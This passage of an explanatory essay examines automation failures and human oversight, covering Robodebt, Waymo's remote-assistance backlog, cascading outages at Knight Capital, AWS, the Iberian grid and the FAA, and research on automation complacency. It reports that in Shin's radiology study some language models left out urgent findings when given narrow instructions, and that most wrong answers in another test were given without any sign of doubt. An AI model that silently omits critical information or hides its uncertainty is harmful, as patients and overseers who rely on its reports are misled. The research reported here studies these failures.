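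By December 2016, newspapers were running many stories about false debts, some of which people had first learned of from debt collectors. They also reported a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the Robodebt scheme, and it ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, while the Prime Minister's statement refers to more than 500,000 victims.

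According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the government announced in May 2020 that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the agency later reduced unpaid ones to zero. Later that year the government settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### When exceptions arrive together

Robodebt's errors were not apparent inside the department, but the failure of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was easy to see. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

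According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. This had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked streets while they waited.

According to a filing to the state regulator by Waymo (2026), the company detected failed signals as early as noon but saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above their usual level. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some local accounts mistook these stops for more than 1,500 separate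 cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so dark signals caused fewer than 1,593.

Requests for remote help can back up quickly even when demand less than doubles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each can answer one request a minute. A normal load of 50 requests a minute then creates no lasting queue, but if a power cut adds 40 more, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to join them will wait more than four minutes. These request and response rates are hypothetical, but they show how an 80% rise in requests can turn a short delay into a blocked road.

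Both calculations about clean records assumed that cases are independent. A power cut breaks that assumption by giving hundreds of cars the same exception within a few hours. A yearly average would not show the danger, because the same number of dark signals spread over a year might never produce a queue. The cause of the exceptions can also weaken the response to them. Waymo's own facilities lost power that afternoon, so at about 3 pm the company started returning some cars to its depot.

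The backlog also affected people outside the company. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city staff called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation supports that view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and had not adjusted them for its current fleet size. The requests were sensible for a few cars, but they could overwhelm the staff when hundreds of cars sent them at once.

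Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out" to remote staff, as a Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes a human check during an unusual event, which may be reasonable, because the cars handled most dark signals and waiting for a person had become a hazard. But the blackout setting helps only in power cuts. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, KQED reported. Any system that refers hard cases to people needs enough staff for peak demand.

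### Do learned models solve the problem?

Learned models are attractive here because nobody has to write out every condition in advance. A model trained on many examples may respond sensibly to a case that matches none of them. For example, it could identify why a message such as "I only worked until December" matters.

Even a cleverer model cannot solve some exceptions, though. Nobody can work out fortnightly earnings from a yearly total alone. In Robodebt's position, a model could at best recognise that it lacked the dates and ask for them. Written rules also have the advantage that outsiders can inspect them. An outsider can find the flaw in the averaging rule by reading it and working through an example by hand. A learned model has no equivalent text, so people have to judge it mainly by testing it.

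*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test, a set of 544 questions that are supposed to be easy for people. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same reasoning. Some questions ask the model to count objects in a picture, and others ask it to follow a simple instruction exactly. Every model answered each question six times.

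The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some of this drop would be expected from repetition alone. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Asking the model again could reveal only the inconsistent errors.

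A model's success on some questions was also weak evidence that it would answer similar ones correctly. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a group of four similar questions, the failures were usually confined to one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. A tester who had tried only the other three would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

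In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that made the question different. This resembles a default branch in code that treats an unknown case as normal, except that no programmer wrote it. Most failures were also silent, since about 95% of failed attempts were wrong answers and only 3% were refusals. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's.

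These results do not show that people would do better. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Four different people answered each question once, so the study cannot show how consistent any one person is. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the test harder for models than a random set of easy questions. They also removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved, which raises the human score.

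People and models differed more clearly in the kinds of mistakes they made. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were less accurate at counting objects and reading text in images. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual perception errors. A manager who assumes that models and people tend to get the same cases wrong may therefore put human checks in the wrong places.

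### Signals outside the assigned task

A model may be able to recognise a danger and still fail to report it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this in June 2026 with 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and also an unrelated, urgent finding such as a collapsed lung that was compressing the heart. When the instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When the instruction was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, the rates fell sharply:

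| Model | Share of cases in which it reported the urgent finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

A stricter instruction, to report the nodule and nothing else, reduced the rate to zero for all four models. One could object that the models were just doing what Shin had asked. Shin replies that people in the classic experiments on inattention also miss things because of their instructions, as when viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. That reply is less convincing for the strict instruction, which explicitly forbids mentioning anything else. The nodule work-up is better evidence, because a doctor who asked for one would want to hear about a collapsed lung.

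The two OpenAI models completed the work-up in about nine cases out of ten but left out the urgent finding in about four out of five. A test of the assigned task would not have revealed these omissions. Written rules have a similar problem, because the person who writes the instruction decides in advance what matters, and a compliant model may leave out the rest.

Not every model behaved this way. On a smaller set of 24 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the urgent finding in 83% to 96% of cases under the narrower instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9%, and GPT-5 never did, although only nine of GPT-5's pairs of answers were usable for the nodule work-up. The difference suggests that training can reduce the problem, and that a larger model or extra reasoning does not automatically do so. The cases were artificial, language models judged the answers, and several of the models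 tested were already old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models in real hospitals.

Shin also gave a second model the original description of each of the 24 cases and GPT-4o mini's report on it, and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. GPT-4o mini had missed the urgent finding in all 24 cases, and the second model caught every one. On 24 similar cases with no urgent finding, the second model raised three false alerts. A hospital that wanted this protection would have to pay for a second review of every scan, including the many with nothing to find.

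## How does a small fault spread before anyone can act?

One wrong output in an automated network can affect thousands of later steps, whereas a missed finding on one scan harms one patient. The damage depends partly on how fast the error spreads and partly on how long people take to notice it and find a way to stop it.

### How faults travel

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), called a system tightly coupled when its steps follow one another with no slack and a part that fails has few substitutes. Software that passes each benefit claim on within a second is tightly coupled, whereas a process in which paper claims sit overnight in a tray is loosely coupled, and a clerk may spot a mistake in the morning.

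Perrow thought tight coupling was most dangerous in complex systems, where parts interact in unexpected ways. People running such a system need to respond quickly, following drilled procedures under central command, but they also need the freedom to investigate and improvise on the spot when something unexpected happens. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that some accidents in these systems are inevitable. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and other "high reliability" organisations disagreed, because the crews seemed to manage both through constant training and overlapping checks. Neither side can predict how often a particular network will fail from its degree of coupling alone.

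Machines can also act on out-of-date information. Many programs check a condition before acting on it. If something delays the action, the condition may no longer hold, but the program acts anyway. Programmers call this a race condition when the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

Backups protect a system much less if they share a flaw. Suppose each of three identical machines fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one day in a million. But if a tenth of each machine's failures come from a bug that all three share, the machines fail together on about one day in 1,000. A shared flaw of this kind crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, when CrowdStrike released a faulty update.

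Protective devices can also make things worse. Suppose three parallel power lines supply a town, each carrying 80% of its capacity. If a device disconnects one line to keep it from overheating, the other two must carry 120% each, so their devices disconnect them as well. The town loses power even though every device worked as intended.

### The race between spread and response

People can prevent the harm only if

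time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time the fault takes to spread.

Alarms mainly help people notice a fault sooner. Understanding it often takes longer than noticing it, because a fault that has spread produces symptoms in many places, most of them far from the cause.

A simple model helps explain why most faults stay small and a few do not. Suppose each failed part causes *m* others to fail on average. The average total, including the first failure, is then 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *m*) as long as *m* is below 1. That total is 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 50 at 0.98. If *m* is above 1, the fault may keep spreading until no parts are left to fail.

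A network that runs closer to its limits has a higher *m*, because each part has less room to take on its neighbours' load. Its operators may not notice, since most faults stay small even when *m* is 0.9. Real networks don't follow this simple model exactly, and *m* can rise during a failure as load shifts onto fewer parts.

Delay does the most harm while a fault is multiplying. A fault that doubles every minute grows about a thousandfold in ten minutes. Other faults do damage at a roughly steady rate, so each minute of delay adds about the same amount.

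### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A fault that ran for about 45 minutes cost Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

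In July 2012, programmers at Knight Capital wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code reused a flag, a setting inside each order, that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. On that server the flag still started Power Peg, and the counter meant to stop it no longer worked.

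| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician installs the new code on seven of eight servers |
| 8:01 am, 1 August | An internal system starts sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, after 97 of these emails, and the eighth server starts flooding it with orders |
| Soon after | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the problem worse |
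| About 10:15 am | Knight stops the orders |

The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

A second technician could have caught the mistake by comparing the eight servers, but Knight had no written procedure that required this. The emails then gave staff 89 minutes to act before trading began, but Knight had not designed them as alerts or assigned anyone to watch for the problem, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who did read one would also have needed to know what Power Peg was and why its name should not be appearing.

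After 9:30, Knight's staff quickly noticed the problem but misunderstood its cause. They reasonably suspected the new code and rolled it back, returning to an earlier recorded state. But that state contained Power Peg, so the seven good servers began to behave like the bad one. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking adequate procedures to guide staff in such an incident.

### Amazon's cloud, 19–20 October 2025

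Many companies rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead of running their own machines. The AWS outage in October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service, at Amazon's large group of data centres in Northern Virginia. Amazon published an account of the sequence of events a few days later.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book. Because the machines behind the service change constantly, Amazon automated the DNS updates. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each pick up and apply these plans. Amazon ran three so that updates could continue if one failed.

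On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but the delay made that check out of date. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up process to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new plan with its old one, which the clean-up deleted because it was many generations old. This left DynamoDB's address record for the region empty.

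Each step made sense by itself. The fault could stay hidden through a lot of normal operation because triggering it took both a long delay in one program and a clean-up by another at exactly the wrong moment.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | The address record is empty, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS record as the cause |
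| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the record |
| 4:14 am | Engineers start restarting machines that manage Amazon's rented servers |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off an automatic safety function that is removing healthy capacity |
| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends |

Deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the record. People had to correct it by hand. They took 50 minutes to find the cause and another hour and 45 minutes to finish the repair.

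The disruption continued after the address was restored. A separate system keeps track of the physical servers that Amazon rents out, and it needs regular contact with each one. It lost many of these contacts while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals expired before it could finish, which created more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually cut the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

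New servers then came online before their network settings reached them. They alternately failed and passed automatic health checks, so the software kept taking usable capacity out of service. This was another form of the three-lines problem, and a person fixed it by switching off these automatic removals.

Amazon's summary gives no sign that staff had a useful warning before 11:48 pm. The best chance to prevent the failure was earlier, when a designer or tester could have made the Enactor repeat its check just before changing the record. Amazon switched off both programs worldwide while it worked on a fix.

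### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power across almost the whole mainland shortly after half past twelve on a spring day. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in 2026. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control and a rapid series of generator disconnections.

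Voltage that is too high or too low can damage equipment. Generators can help lower it by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. Many of Spain's conventional power stations were required to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Under the rules at the time, most wind and solar plants instead kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When such a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less, so the voltage around it could rise.

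| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:07 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in a first oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, wider oscillation runs through the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage in Spain begins a steady rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses about 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | More plants disconnect, which brings the loss to over 2,000 megawatts |
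| 12:33:21 | Protective devices cut the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapse |

Operators responded to the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain, and the swings died down. But lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage, so these measures also left the grid's voltage closer to its upper limit.

As the voltage rose, devices disconnected plants to protect equipment. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained. The loss of generation also lowered the grid's frequency, so emergency equipment cut off customers, a standard way to rebalance supply and demand. But this also reduced the load on the lines, which tended to raise the voltage further.

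The collapse came 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected, too soon for any control room to have diagnosed the problem and coordinated a response. The last realistic chance to act was in the ten minutes between the second oscillation and the steady rise in voltage, when operators could still connect equipment that lowers voltage. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, the grid operator called for another conventional power station in the south at 12:26, but it could not have been ready until about 2 pm, too late to help.

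More attentive staff would have solved only part of the problem. Plants that adjusted automatically to the voltage could have responded within seconds. The government's inquiry also judged some of the disconnections improper, which suggests that better settings on protective devices would have slowed the cascade. Portugal's grid was fully back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 am.

### The air traffic failure of 13 November 2026

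At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radar and communication signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 US centres that direct high-altitude flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 pm. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

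The trouble started during maintenance at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, was replacing a copper line with optical fibre. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the work to a House subcommittee on 1 December. A technician first tried to install a new router, a device that directs network traffic, on 21 October, and failed. On 13 November the router again would not configure properly. The technician, unaware of a fault in the new fibre line, forced the change through, and a flood of signals spread over a backup copper line.

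The flood amounted to roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*), more than older equipment on the network could handle. It also affected controllers' backup lines (Funk, 2026, *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*), which were little help because the fault could reach them through the same network as the main lines.

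Accounts of the cause still differ. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the contractor had configured the router wrongly and created a "loop of data", according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the new device, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it.

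These explanations can all be partly true, because a forced configuration could expose an incompatibility that a normal one would not. But a mistake in Arkansas may not be the only cause. A router that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, a few weeks earlier also had problems, and the network stabilized only after the contractor blocked traffic from both sites.

The FAA was understandably confident before the work, because officials counted at least 68 earlier installations of these devices without trouble and the technician was experienced. But by the rule of three, 68 trouble-free installations are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%, and they provide little evidence about an installation on a faulty line. According to *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026), the FAA usually does maintenance at major sites overnight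 but had allowed daytime work at remote ones because it judged the risk low. That judgement was reasonable given the site's size, but not given its connections to the rest of the network.

People had several chances to intervene. After the failed attempt in October, someone could have tested the fibre line before anyone returned. On 13 November, the technician could have stopped when the router would not configure, but although fully involved in the step, the technician lacked the information needed to judge it. Once the flood began, controllers noticed the symptoms but were slow to find the source. Duffy argued that the ground stop would have been shorter if L3Harris had located the router sooner (Funk, 2026, *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter if L3Harris had*).

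Duffy has an interest in blaming the contractor, since the FAA is responsible for supervising it. But he also admitted to senators that the agency's oversight had fallen short and that people with the right skills were hard to find, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris has promised to invest in better monitoring. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, and none of these accounts attributes any part of the failure to AI.

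### The bank and National Security Agency outages

Within days of the ground stop, outages hit Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. AI may have contributed indirectly. AI models now find security flaws in software very quickly, and organisations are hurrying to install fixes, called patches, before attackers can use the flaws.

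The most direct evidence is in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patching was linked to both the NSA and the bank outages. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. The pressure on staff is easier to confirm, because Bank of America had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

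More patches can mean more outages even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose one patch in 1,000 breaks something important. A bank that installs 200 patches a month should expect such a failure about every five months. At 2,000 a month, it should expect two failures a month, or four if hurried testing doubles the failure rate. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update fully. Delaying a patch is also risky, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until someone fixes it.

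Other evidence is less clear. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. A patch could have introduced that bug, but Chase's explanation does not establish this. The claims about patching are also second-hand, coming from a senator's office and a report of what officials told Congress. Hurried patching is probably at least part of the explanation, but the NSA and the banks have not published anything like Amazon's step-by-step account.

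eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) reports that investigators traced almost all of the November failures to routine maintenance or software bugs. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the failures. Experts quoted in the article also blame ageing, complicated systems. One of them, Kalle Lyytinen of Case Western Reserve University, says companies are cutting the staff who maintain their software and can find a defect when something breaks. These were failures of human maintenance and old equipment as well as of automation.

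The wave was unusual by one measure but not by another. The outage-tracking service Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But over the previous 30 days it counted three major outages, fewer than the typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had little in common and that cascading failures go back decades.

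### What the cases share and where they differ

| | Earliest sign of trouble | How fast it spread | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes before trading began | From the first orders of the day | About 45 minutes |
| Amazon | No useful warning in the company's summary | At once, when the record became empty | 14½ hours |
| Iberian grid | Half an hour before the collapse | 27 seconds from the first large loss | Over 15 hours |
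| US air traffic | Failed installation 23 days earlier | Soon after the router went live | About 4¾ hours |

Three of these four failures gave some warning, but the warnings were hard to interpret. Knight's emails referred to a function that the firm no longer used. The oscillations in Spain were a sign of one problem, and the response to them contributed to another. The router's failure to configure looked like a routine fault. Staff needed time and specialist knowledge to work out what was wrong, and in each case they had neither while the system kept running.

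Knight's and the FAA's failures followed directly from human errors during maintenance, and the bank outages may have too, but at Amazon two programs produced the fault during routine operation. Faster human action could have saved Knight most of its money, whereas in Spain only automatic equipment was acting in the final half-minute. In all these cases, people failed to stop the fault in time. Faults that staff catch early rarely lead to an official report, so we can't tell from these cases how often people succeed.

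The systems also differed in whether they could stop safely. Airliners can wait at the gate, so the FAA could halt departures before it knew what was wrong. Grid operators cannot pause the grid while they work out a problem. Knight could have disconnected its software from the market, but its staff first tried to fix the cause, which they misidentified. L3Harris ended the flood by blocking two sites, and the companies involved were still arguing about its cause more than two weeks later.

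## Why do people assigned to watch automation miss its errors?

Knight Capital's staff missed 97 warning emails, partly because nobody had the job of reading them. Assigning someone to watch a system solves that problem, but the person may still miss its errors. Errors may be too rare to hold anyone's attention, and people come to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong. People also lose track of a process they aren't running, and many systems now produce more output than anyone can read. These causes often act together but need different remedies. For example, a shorter shift helps someone whose attention is fading, but not someone who has one minute to check thirty pages.

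### Rare errors

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited concerns fatigue, but rarity causes people to miss things even when they are fresh. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

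Some of this loss is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose an unusual feature appears in 90% of a system's faulty outputs and 5% of its sound ones. If 10% of all outputs are faulty, an output with this feature has a 67% chance of being faulty. If a better version of the system gets only 0.1% of outputs wrong, the chance falls below 2%, and a reviewer who investigates every such output will find about 55 false alarms for each real error. Most people would stop investigating, which may be the right choice if the errors are spelling mistakes but the wrong one if they are incorrect drug doses.

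### Reliable systems and busy people

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant. Forty participants used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

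After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. In the main experiment, they detected about a third of the failures, compared with about four-fifths in the other group. But participants who only had to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Participants in the main experiment missed failures because other work competed for their attention.

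A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), supports this result. It concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

Automation bias can also involve following bad advice. Skitka and colleagues tested both kinds of error in a 1999 paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 80 students each responded to 100 events in a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and map were always right.

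| Average errors per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 5.0 | 16.1 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 events with wrong instructions | 3.9 | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 events | 11.3 | 16.3 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about modern cockpits. The aid also reduced total errors by almost a third. If the students' error rates for each kind of event stayed the same, the aid would increase total errors only if it were wrong about more than roughly a fifth of events. This calculation counts all errors equally, but in a real cockpit one missed engine warning could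 matter more than a dozen late radio calls.

The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task were much more likely to follow its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Telling people that a system makes mistakes may therefore change their opinion of it without changing how they work.

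Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and telling students that they must check all made no difference to either kind of error. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events. A missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a person nothing to check.

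Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had not been there, so an operator's honest statement that they checked is weak evidence that they did.

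Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the person is at fault, which leads managers to respond with training or new procedures that leave other causes in place. The 1993 experiment supports this objection, since the same task was easy when participants had nothing else to do.

### Losing track of the process

A person can be alert and suspicious and still not know what the system is doing. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People who run a process by hand gain much of it from making decisions, while those who only watch have to make a separate effort.

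Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system, software that applies rules taken from human experts, helped participants choose between options and then failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it most likely caused the loss.

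A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation tended to improve routine performance, but it also tended to reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, on a scale from −1 (more automation always made results worse) to 1 (more automation always made them better). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

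The pattern was stronger in experiments comparing software that only analyses a situation with software that also recommends or chooses an action. In these experiments, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though each figure came from at most six experiments. People seem to stay better informed when they choose an action themselves than when they read an analysis and accept a recommendation. The correlations measure how consistent the effect is, not how much worse people perform.

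Jamieson and Skraaning dispute whether the result applies to real control rooms. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used only students, and the other four offer little support for the result. In their own study, licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic scenarios in a full simulator. More automation improved the operators' situation awareness and did not change their performance on the main task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents the case against the effect at greater length.

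In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the meta-analysis, which several of them wrote, by arguing that the nuclear study's simulation and measures limit what it can show. The results that Jamieson and Skraaning first listed do lack a score for returning to manual control after a breakdown, which is where the effect should be largest. But the student experiments aren't conclusive either. One of them, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), is among the few in the meta-analysis in which awareness improved with more automation. The lumberjack effect is well supported for people who have just learned a simple task, but its size among experienced operators remains uncertain.

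### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One person sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

| Time before impact | Event |
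|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software repeatedly changes its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and a programmed one-second delay begins |
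| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system mishandled this exception, and the operator was the only person who could have caught the error.

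The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was roughly 110 metres away when its radar detected Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described the long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for inadequate safeguards against complacency and for poor supervision of its operators. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

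Watching television at the wheel is worse than the lapses that students made in the laboratory, and most monitors would not do it. But Uber had designed a job in which an operator could do it for long periods without consequence, because the car usually drove well. The company had also cut its crews from two people to one in late 2017, and it went back to two after the crash. Skitka's result gives some reason to doubt that a second person doubles the chance of spotting a problem, but a second person would probably have objected to the operator's use of the phone.

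It is also unclear how far the crash reflects ordinary driving with partial automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier research as mixed, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

### More output than anyone can read

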